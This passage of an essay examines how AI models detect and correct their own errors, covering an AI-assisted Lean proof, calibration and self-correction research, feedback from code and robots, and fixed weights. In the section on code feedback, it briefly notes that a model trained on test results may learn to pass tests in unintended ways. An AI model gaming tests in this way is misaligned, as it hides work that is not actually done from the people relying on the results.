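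The first version was far from elegant. Alpöge called the code "full of rubbish", according to Le Fil IA's French account, *« C’était une blague »* (2026). Five days after its release, Anthropic published a readable edition of about 478,000 lines, produced with Claude, as Dehaye recounts in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026). Lean's users had shortened the original by only about a fifth. The new edition looks like the large-scale rearrangement that Wentworth thought models wouldn't do, although a model that reorganises a proof when asked hasn't necessarily noticed for itself that the proof needed it. More than 2,000 further changes over the next two days left the length about the same, and Dehaye thinks a much shorter version will need a bigger new idea.

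Human mathematicians need outside checks too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo had described the draft as far from ready, so this isn't a fair comparison between a person and a model, but it does show that models can help find errors a careful author hasn't yet removed.

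The proof is therefore strong evidence that models can build large consistent structures, at least when something outside the model tests each piece. Mathematics is also unusually suited to this, because a proof that follows from accepted axioms needs no comparison with the physical world. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

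### Knowing when an answer is wrong

*LLMs aren't world models (2025)*, a programmer's essay from August of that year, predicted that models would never handle large code bases autonomously or reliably know what they don't know. The programmer reached this conclusion after playing chess against a model that lost track of the board by the ninth move. The first prediction looks weak after a 17-million-line proof, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance, but the second has held up better.

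Models have some information about their own reliability. In August 2026, Claude found a new result about the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, though not a full proof of the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the hypothesis within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". One surprising event can't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, and human forecasters had expected the proof around 2035. Claude's confidence that higher estimates were wrong is harder to defend. When Claude reviewed the forecast, it recognised that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist.

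*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes a test of 16 models from eight laboratories, in which the models' knowledge of their own abilities often didn't carry over to combined tasks or change in response to feedback. Models' stated confidence does tend to be higher when they are right, so the main problem seems to be that they don't use such signals to decide what to do, which psychologists call monitoring without control.

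Training can make models better at declining to answer when they are unsure. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in September 2025 that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, although it gave slightly fewer correct answers (22% versus 24%).

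Noticing an error after making it is a separate skill from avoiding it. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without any outside information. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89% after a second review, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers used the correct answers to tell it when to stop revising, accuracy rose to 97.5%, which suggests that the model could fix some mistakes but couldn't reliably tell when it had made one.

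Ken Tsui's experiments in 2025 suggest that language models often can correct their own errors but don't. Tsui put the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models tested failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, although they could correct the same errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error prevented most of these failures. Tsui suspected that the training text was the cause, since people usually leave their false starts out of what they publish.

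Later models get practice in correcting false starts during training. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained without examples of how to reason. It was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it rechecked its earlier steps more often. Zichen Liu and colleagues soon found similar rechecking in the underlying model before this training, so the rewards probably strengthened a habit the model had already learned from text.

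### Text, code and robot arms

A correction in text is someone's opinion. A user who tells a model that its answer is wrong may be mistaken, and a model trained to please people may give up a correct answer. A correction from another model, or from the same one, may repeat the original error.

When a model runs a program, the result depends on what the program does, not on what anyone believes about it. If a model writes code as though a list starts at position 1 in a language that counts from 0, it will get an error or the wrong item, even if every comment in the code repeats the mistake. Running code is also quick, repeatable and takes little compute, so developers can train a model on millions of results. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model invents its own programming problems, attempts them and learns from whether the code produces the right output.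 This is somewhat like what the children did when they took gears off a toy to see what would happen.

But code gives feedback only about what someone thought to test. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing, and a model that learns from test results may learn to pass the tests in unintended ways. Lean has the same limit. It can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions capture what mathematicians meant, so people had to vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

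A robot arm can fail for reasons that nobody wrote down. If it squeezes a paper cup too hard, the cup collapses, even if no engineer's test covered the strength of paper. This feedback is slower and messier than an error message. Identical movements can have different results, restarting the robot doesn't undo a spill, and the spill doesn't show which of the last hundred movements caused it.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a model on this kind of experience in November 2025. Its robots first learned from human demonstrations of tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. They then practised while people sometimes took over to correct them. A second part of the system learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing. It used these predictions to identify which movements had helped or hurt, though people still had to decide what counted as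 success. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled how many the robots completed per hour and roughly halved their failures.

For an agent that acts through software, feedback is useful only if it changes the next attempt. Upreti and colleagues contrast an agent that repeats a failed command with one that identifies the type of error and switches strategy. They report that on TRIP-Bench, where a single task can involve more than 150 tool calls, agents succeeded no more than half the time on the easier problems and less than 10% of the time on hard ones. These final scores don't show whether the agents failed to notice errors, failed to respond to them or lacked some other skill.

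Action can also affect what a model's states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière think past success helps determine what a state represents. If they are right, a robot's state could come to represent cups through the robot's successes and failures at handling them without crushing them, independently of what anyone wrote about cups.

### Fixed weights

Surprise corrects language models mostly during training, before anyone uses them. The model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, and its error is −log p, which information theorists call surprisal. Training pushes that piece's score up with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so the push is 99 times stronger when the model gave the piece a 1% chance than when it gave it a 99% chance. Like Stahl and Feigenson's infants, the model learns more from what it didn't expect, but unlike them, it can't choose what to look at next or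 handle an object to test it. Training that rewards a model for the results of its own actions removes part of that difference.

A model's weights usually stay the same once people are using it, but its internal activity changes with everything in the conversation. A correction can therefore affect the rest of a conversation and then disappear. Some agents save notes for later sessions, but Upreti and colleagues warn that an agent with adequate memory can still fail to reconcile new information with old. Shtulman and Valcarcel's students seem to have had a similar problem.

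Developers keep a model's weights fixed mainly for practical reasons. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that further training can teach a model new skills but interferes with what it already knows. Developers would also have to test a model that was always changing, and one user's false corrections could affect everyone else. But neural networks don't require fixed weights. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, sometimes generates many variations on a hard problem, attempts them and trains on its successes before returning to the original. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, updating its weights for days as it worked on them.

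Lasting revision also seems too strict a requirement for having human concepts. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison almost completely lost the ability to form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. Few people would say that his concept of a dog had stopped being a human one. Defenders of the repair proposal could reply that he had formed the concept earlier, through normal human trial and correction. But that reply depends on the concept's history, and a model has a history of correction too.

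By Adler's definition, a person and a model with fixed weights differ in kind, because only the person can make lasting changes to their concepts during use. The difference is superficial, since engineers can remove it and in a few systems already have. The differences in how well people and models notice errors and act on them look more like differences in degree. Models are worse at this than careful people in many situations, but training has improved them, and people are often bad at it too.

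Where repair starts is harder to classify. The infants investigated the ball without being asked, whereas developers usually choose a model's tasks and decide what earns a reward. Researchers have tried to give artificial agents something like curiosity by rewarding them for reaching situations they can't predict. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put such an agent in a maze with a television showing unpredictable images, and it tended to stop exploring and change channels, which is the raindrop problem that infants somehow mostly avoid.
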